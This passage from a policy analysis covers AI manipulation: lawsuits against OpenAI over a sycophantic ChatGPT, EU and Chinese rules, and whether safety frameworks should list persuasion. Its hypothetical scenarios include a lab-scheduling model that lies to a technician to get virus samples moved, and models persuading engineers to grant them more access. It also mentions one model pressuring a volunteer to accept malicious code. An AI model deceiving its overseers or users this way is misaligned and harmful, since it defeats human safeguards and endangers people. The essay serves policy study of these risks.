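The claims about advertising and warnings concern what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT, so OpenAI could address them with clearer warnings and leave the chatbot unchanged. The design-defect claim is more relevant to manipulation because it concerns how ChatGPT behaves with users. For example, Florida alleges that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations lets it simulate a personal connection and draws users into talking longer. OpenAI gave that allegation some support in its account of the April 2025 update, where it acknowledged that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

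Florida wants court orders against these practices, damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer-protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their central claim, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encourages users to trust it and spend more time with it. The states allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents, the authorities or friends, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking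 agents'* (2026).

The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This demand is about loss of control, and a judge may doubt that a consumer-protection law can support it.

OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants industry-wide policies. In August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and the Associated Press notes that all the allegations may concern events before that release. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. The states' suits are still at an early stage, and OpenAI may raise a free-speech defence.

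A similar campaign against Meta over harm to children suggests what the states could win. Attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 and announced a settlement in August 2026. The settlement still needs court approval, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It would require Meta to make major changes to Instagram and Facebook within months. States can therefore force a company to redesign a product, but this took nearly three years, while OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days.

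### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections and users' mental well-being.

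Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must also undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. That access could be valuable for studying manipulation, because most existing evidence comes from paid experiments.

It is less clear whether the duties cover ordinary conversations. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search feature, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, it could examine which news sites ChatGPT cites during an election campaign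 but might not be able to examine private conversations in which ChatGPT flatters a lonely user.

The Digital Services Act requires a company to assess these risks before adding features likely to have a critical impact on them, but the company does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. As a last resort, if a continuing violation involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the Commission can ask national authorities to seek a court order temporarily restricting access to the service.

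### China's rules on emotional AI

China's rules on AI that offers ongoing emotional interaction come closer than the American laws to banning manipulation outright. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not use "emotional manipulation" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. They also may not cater excessively to users or make them emotionally dependent.

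The widower would have a good claim under these rules, which, unlike the EU's AI Act, do not require "significant harm". If he tried to end a conversation, the chatbot could not try to keep him talking.

Providers must assess a service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this before they list the service. If a provider refuses to correct violations, the authorities can order it to stop offering the service. Fines reach only about $30,000, so such an order is a much greater threat.

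The rules exclude work assistants and services that only answer factual questions, and probably do not apply to foreign companies. Their ban on political content, such as incitement to subversion, protects the state from critics but does little to prevent covert persuasion of citizens. The rules are also too new for anyone to know how strictly officials will enforce them.

### Where these laws do better than a list, and where they fall short

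| Route | Acts before release? | Reaches the model's developer? | Covers political influence? | Can stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's behaviour tests | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | Yes, if OpenAI decides to |
| New York and California companion laws | Only by requiring a protocol | Only if it runs the chatbot | No | Yes, by court order |
| Private and state suits | No, though the threat of a suit may | Yes | Not in the main allegations | Yes, by court order |
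| Digital Services Act | Partly, for risky new features | Only if it runs the service | Yes | Temporarily, as a last resort |
| China's rules | Yes, by requiring an assessment | Only if it provides the service | Only through bans on content | Yes, by official order |

These laws generally handle harm to individual users better than a list of catastrophic risks does. A single suicide is enough for a lawsuit, though it is far below any threshold on such a list. A court can read the conversation that preceded the death and doesn't need a score for the model's persuasiveness. Lawsuits can also cover unintended flattery, which Google DeepMind's misuse threshold leaves out. Consumer law applies to models of any size, unlike the EU's and California's rules for frontier models.

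The laws are much weaker on political influence. Consumer law generally protects people as buyers and users, and the laws on AI companions concentrate on self-harm and minors. The Digital Services Act covers elections, but mainly through duties on the largest platforms and search engines. If a lobby group used an openly available model on its own computers to run 5,000 social media accounts posing as pensioners, the social networks would have duties under the Act, but the model's developer would not.

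These laws also do not protect an AI company's engineers from manipulation by the model they oversee, because an engineer at work is not a consumer. Their protection depends on the company's own controls and on rules about loss of control.

Lawsuits can still influence a company before it releases a model, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test for it. But this works only if the company could afford the damages. Economists call this limit the judgment-proof problem, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little money may be left for people harmed later. Paying for a disaster that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, would bankrupt most AI developers, so liability would give them too little reason to prevent one. A duty to assess and reduce the risk before release would require precautions that the threat of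 a lawsuit doesn't give them enough reason to take.

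## Three scenarios tested against each definition of severe risk

Lawsuits and consumer law mostly deal with harm after it has happened, so it matters which harms a developer has to consider beforehand. Three invented cases, with illustrative figures, show how much the existing definitions differ on this.

In the election case, a foreign intelligence service uses a frontier model to run thousands of fake accounts, which befriend undecided voters in a country where 30 million people vote. The campaign raises one candidate's share from 49% to 51%, a gain of 600,000 votes, and that candidate wins. Nobody discovers the campaign for a year. This effect is about 30 times as large as the one calculated earlier for a campaign that texts voters, well beyond what the evidence shows such a campaign can do today.

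In the chatbot case, a chatbot with one billion users tends to agree with whatever they already believe. Nobody designed it to harm anyone, but over a year it seriously harms one million of them (0.1%), one at a time. It encourages some to stop taking their medication and convinces others that their families are plotting against them.

In the laboratory case, managers at a high-security laboratory tell the model that schedules work there to clear a backlog. The model falsely tells a technician that her supervisor has approved moving virus samples to a less secure room. The virus escapes and kills 5,000 people.

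### How each definition decides

The table shows whether each case would count as a severe, catastrophic or systemic risk, and what decides the result.

| Case | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | No: harm to democracy does not count | No: harm to democracy does not count | Yes: harm to democracy counts | Probably: harm to democracy can count, but "severe scale" is undefined |
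| Chatbot | Probably not: the company can correct the fault, and the harm is hard to measure | No: the harm does not come from a single incident | Probably, but as a risk to public mental health | No: nobody is misusing the model |
| Laboratory | The number of deaths is high enough, but OpenAI has no measure for this route | Probably: more than 50 people die in one incident, and the model evades its user's control | Yes: biological accidents count, with no minimum number of deaths | Not as manipulation, because nobody is misusing the model |

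The election scenario would fall outside OpenAI's and California's definitions even if the campaign had a larger effect on the vote, because it could move the vote by 20 points without killing anyone or destroying any property. However, OpenAI's 2026 compliance document would cover this campaign.

The chatbot case has by far the most victims, yet only the EU Code is likely to cover it. A million grave injuries would far exceed OpenAI's threshold of "thousands", and OpenAI does not require them to come from one incident. But OpenAI does require harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and a company can correct a chatbot's behaviour, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became too flattering. A correction comes too late for people already harmed, and the company has to notice the problem first.

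The harm could be difficult to notice. Suppose 1% of people would suffer a similar crisis in any given year without the chatbot, and 1.1% would with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 163,000 users and as many non-users for a year. That is more than 30 times as many people as took part in all of Google DeepMind's manipulation studies.

Unlike California's single-incident rule, the EU AI Act's bans on manipulation cover harms "that may be accumulated over time", according to Recital 29.

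The *Code of Practice* (2025) might not count the chatbot's effect as harmful manipulation, because nobody planned it and the definition covers "strategic" distortion. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. A signatory must also report serious harm to even one person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

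The case could count for Google DeepMind if fraudsters had set up the chatbot to harm the same million people.

In the laboratory case, the number of deaths matters less than how the model caused them. Sixty deaths would have been enough harm to meet California's definition but not OpenAI's. The 5,000 deaths are enough for both, but OpenAI's biological thresholds concern helping people create biological threats, and this virus already existed. OpenAI also has no threshold for social engineering, and it could argue that the risk is not "net new" because a human impostor could have told the technician the same lie in 2021.

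SB 53 probably covers the laboratory case through its clause on models that evade their user's control. It would also apply if the laboratory belonged to an AI company that had not yet released the model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The result could change if the model persuaded an official instead of a technician. If it talked an American defence official into ordering a lawful air strike, California's exemption for lawful federal government activity might exclude the case, regardless of the number of deaths. The official would clearly be a high-stakes decision-maker under the EU Code, but the technician might not be.

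### Arguments for listing manipulation

A con artist can work on only a few people at a time. When a billion people use the same model, a tactic that harms one user in a thousand harms a million people. The best counterargument to this concern is that one correction to the model can also protect all of its users, whereas nobody could retrain a million human flatterers. This holds when the developer runs the service and knows about the fault, but not for downloaded models, because the developer cannot change those copies.

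Political change can be hard to reverse because the winners of an election gain power over the institutions that could reverse it. They may appoint judges, rewrite electoral rules and choose who investigates the campaign. Linch also worries that persuasion could do slower damage by entrenching preferences that people would not have reached by better reflection, or by spreading false beliefs that leave them less able to cope with superhuman AI.

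A sceptic can reply that voters get another chance at the next election, and that most changes of opinion in experiments fade within months. But a vote still counts after the voter's opinion has changed back. Courts can sometimes intervene before the next election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election between its two rounds in December 2024, after intelligence reports of an alleged coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate, and the country voted again in May 2025. The court could act in time only because the reports came before the second round, whereas in the invented election nobody discovers the campaign until the winner has been in office for a year.

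Manipulation can also be a means to catastrophes that nearly every list includes. In the laboratory case, the technician was a safeguard against a biological accident, and the model got past her by lying. The critic's reply that a list doesn't need an entry for every method is reasonable if tests for the listed risks cover manipulation. The biological evaluation that OpenAI's framework gives as an example measures what information a model can provide and whether it can use tools, for instance to order materials online, but not whether it could persuade someone to break a safety rule.

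Supporters of listing persuasion also value early measurement, even if it is crude. Mowshowitz regretted that OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels, because they had helped people think about how dangerous each model was. He had used the old scale to make his own estimates for GPT-4 Turbo. A company that starts measuring only once it is worried will have no earlier results to compare with.

OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, but a company can do that and still test its models beforehand.

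A stronger reply is that a company can measure a risk early without calling it severe. OpenAI could make persuasion a Research Category, and Google DeepMind could set a Tracked Capability Level, one of its lower thresholds, for manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises these levels because they prompt a company to act before a risk becomes severe. The case for early measurement therefore supports listing persuasion and manipulation, but not necessarily among the gravest risks.

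### Arguments against listing it

There is no agreed threshold for manipulation. Even a perfect measurement of its effect would not settle where to set one, because a two-point shift decides a close election but not a landslide. Thresholds for other risks are also vague, though. Google DeepMind kept CBRN on its list even though, according to the same review of its framework, it separates "significant" from "severe" CBRN harm without explaining the difference.

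Google DeepMind found in its experiments that a model's effect also depends on its audience and the setting. A speaker at a 2021 panel held by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, called manipulation a "success concept", meaning that to say a practice manipulates people, one has to show its outcome as well as the practice itself. On this view, testing the model alone cannot show that it manipulates people.

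Biological risk also depends on the setting, since a model's advice is more dangerous to the public if the person asking has a laboratory. Developers deal with this by specifying who the user is. OpenAI's High threshold concerns "novice" users with basic technical training, and Google DeepMind relies on "reference scenarios". A company could do the same for manipulation by choosing reference audiences, such as undecided voters or recently bereaved people, but it might miss the audience that matters.

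Several people usually have to make choices before manipulation leads to mass harm. In the election scenario, voters decide how to vote, and the winner decides what to do in office. In the laboratory scenario, the technician could have phoned her supervisor. Each choice is a chance to prevent the harm, and it also makes the developer seem less responsible. But a bioweapon attack also depends on human choices, including the terrorist's choice to carry it out. Fraud law does not excuse a swindler because the victim signed the cheque, since the swindler corrupted that choice. The need for these choices is a better reason to lower the estimated probability of harm than to ignore the harm. The objection is strongest for elections, where the damage depends on what a government later does.

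Letting companies or states decide what counts as manipulation is also dangerous. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) collect several competing definitions. One defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs, which would include a chatbot that teaches chemistry. Another describes AI manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition of AI deception covers only the systematic creation of false beliefs, so it would miss a chatbot that uses true statements to make someone feel guilty. A government that could choose among such definitions might classify the opposition's arguments as manipulation, and a company might do the same to criticism of its products.

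The best reply to this objection is that developers already make these choices when they train their models, usually in private. A listing that required them to publish their definitions and transcripts would let others challenge their judgement. Narrower rules would also leave less room for abuse. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) finds the Code's wording on democratic processes too abstract and wants it to name concrete threats to elections, including vote suppression. A tester can check whether a model will give voters a false polling date without deciding which party is right about immigration. But a list of such tactics would not cover a campaign that relied on friendly conversation and selective facts. The objection is therefore stronger against broad bans and limits on what models may say than against a duty to test and disclose.

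The last objection is that adding manipulation would take effort away from deadlier risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". A company's senior safety staff have limited time, and studies with human participants are slow. A critic could cite the long section on manipulation in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report as a sign of diverted effort, though page count is a poor measure of how much work was done.

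Supporters can reply that the work requires different people, since a virologist who tests for biological risk would not otherwise be running persuasion experiments. Linch would also reject the assumption that other risks are deadlier, because he ranks persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about. But he concedes that AI persuasion has had little effect on the real world so far. On present evidence, the concern about dilution justifies spending less on manipulation risk than on the risk of biological weapons, but still spending something.

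### Manipulation as a factor that worsens other risks

A company could leave manipulation off its list but test for it within each listed risk. Its biological assessment would also test whether the model can persuade laboratory staff to ignore a safety rule. Its cybersecurity and loss-of-control assessments would also test whether the model can persuade a help desk to reset a password or engineers to give it more access, respectively.

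Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have precedents for this approach. Some of OpenAI's Research Categories cover abilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. Google DeepMind describes the ability to automate AI research as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" for several kinds of severe harm.

This approach avoids the need to invent a threshold for manipulation. If the model's persuasive ability makes a mass-casualty accident more likely, the company can use its existing threshold for biological harm. Testers would also not have to judge political arguments. However, when several teams share a task, each may leave it to the others, so the company would need to make someone responsible for the tests with people.

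This approach would cover the laboratory case well, but not the election or the chatbot. It also would not cover a model that persuades an official to start a conventional war, unless the model was acting outside human control.

### Listing only high-stakes decision-makers

Another compromise would keep only the part of the EU Code's definition that concerns high-stakes decision-makers. A single disastrous order is easier to trace than a campaign's effect on millions of votes. Testers could recruit retired officials for simulated crises and have a model try to push them towards a bad decision. Such a test would cost little compared with a study of the general public, though retired officials may be more relaxed in an exercise than serving officials would be in a real crisis.

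The entry would need to separate manipulation from ordinary lobbying, since officials hear persuasive arguments every day. It could do so by requiring deception or a hidden purpose. It would then cover a model that invented an intelligence report to win support for a strike, but not one that openly argued for the strike.

Rank is also a poor guide to who can cause a disaster. The laboratory technician doesn't have much authority, and neither did the volunteer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured to accept malicious code. A better definition would depend on what someone's decision could cause. It could use California's threshold and cover anyone whose single decision could lead to more than 50 deaths, which would include both the technician and the defence official. It should also cover the assistants who write an official's briefings, because a model could mislead the official through them.

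With that change, the entry would cover the laboratory case and the decision to start a war. A company could combine it with tests of manipulation under each of the other risks, at much less cost than assessing influence on whole populations. Consumer law would still give the chatbot's users some protection. But the company would have no duty to test whether its model could swing an election. The compromise is therefore acceptable only to people who think other institutions can protect the vote, or that a stolen election is not a catastrophe in itself.
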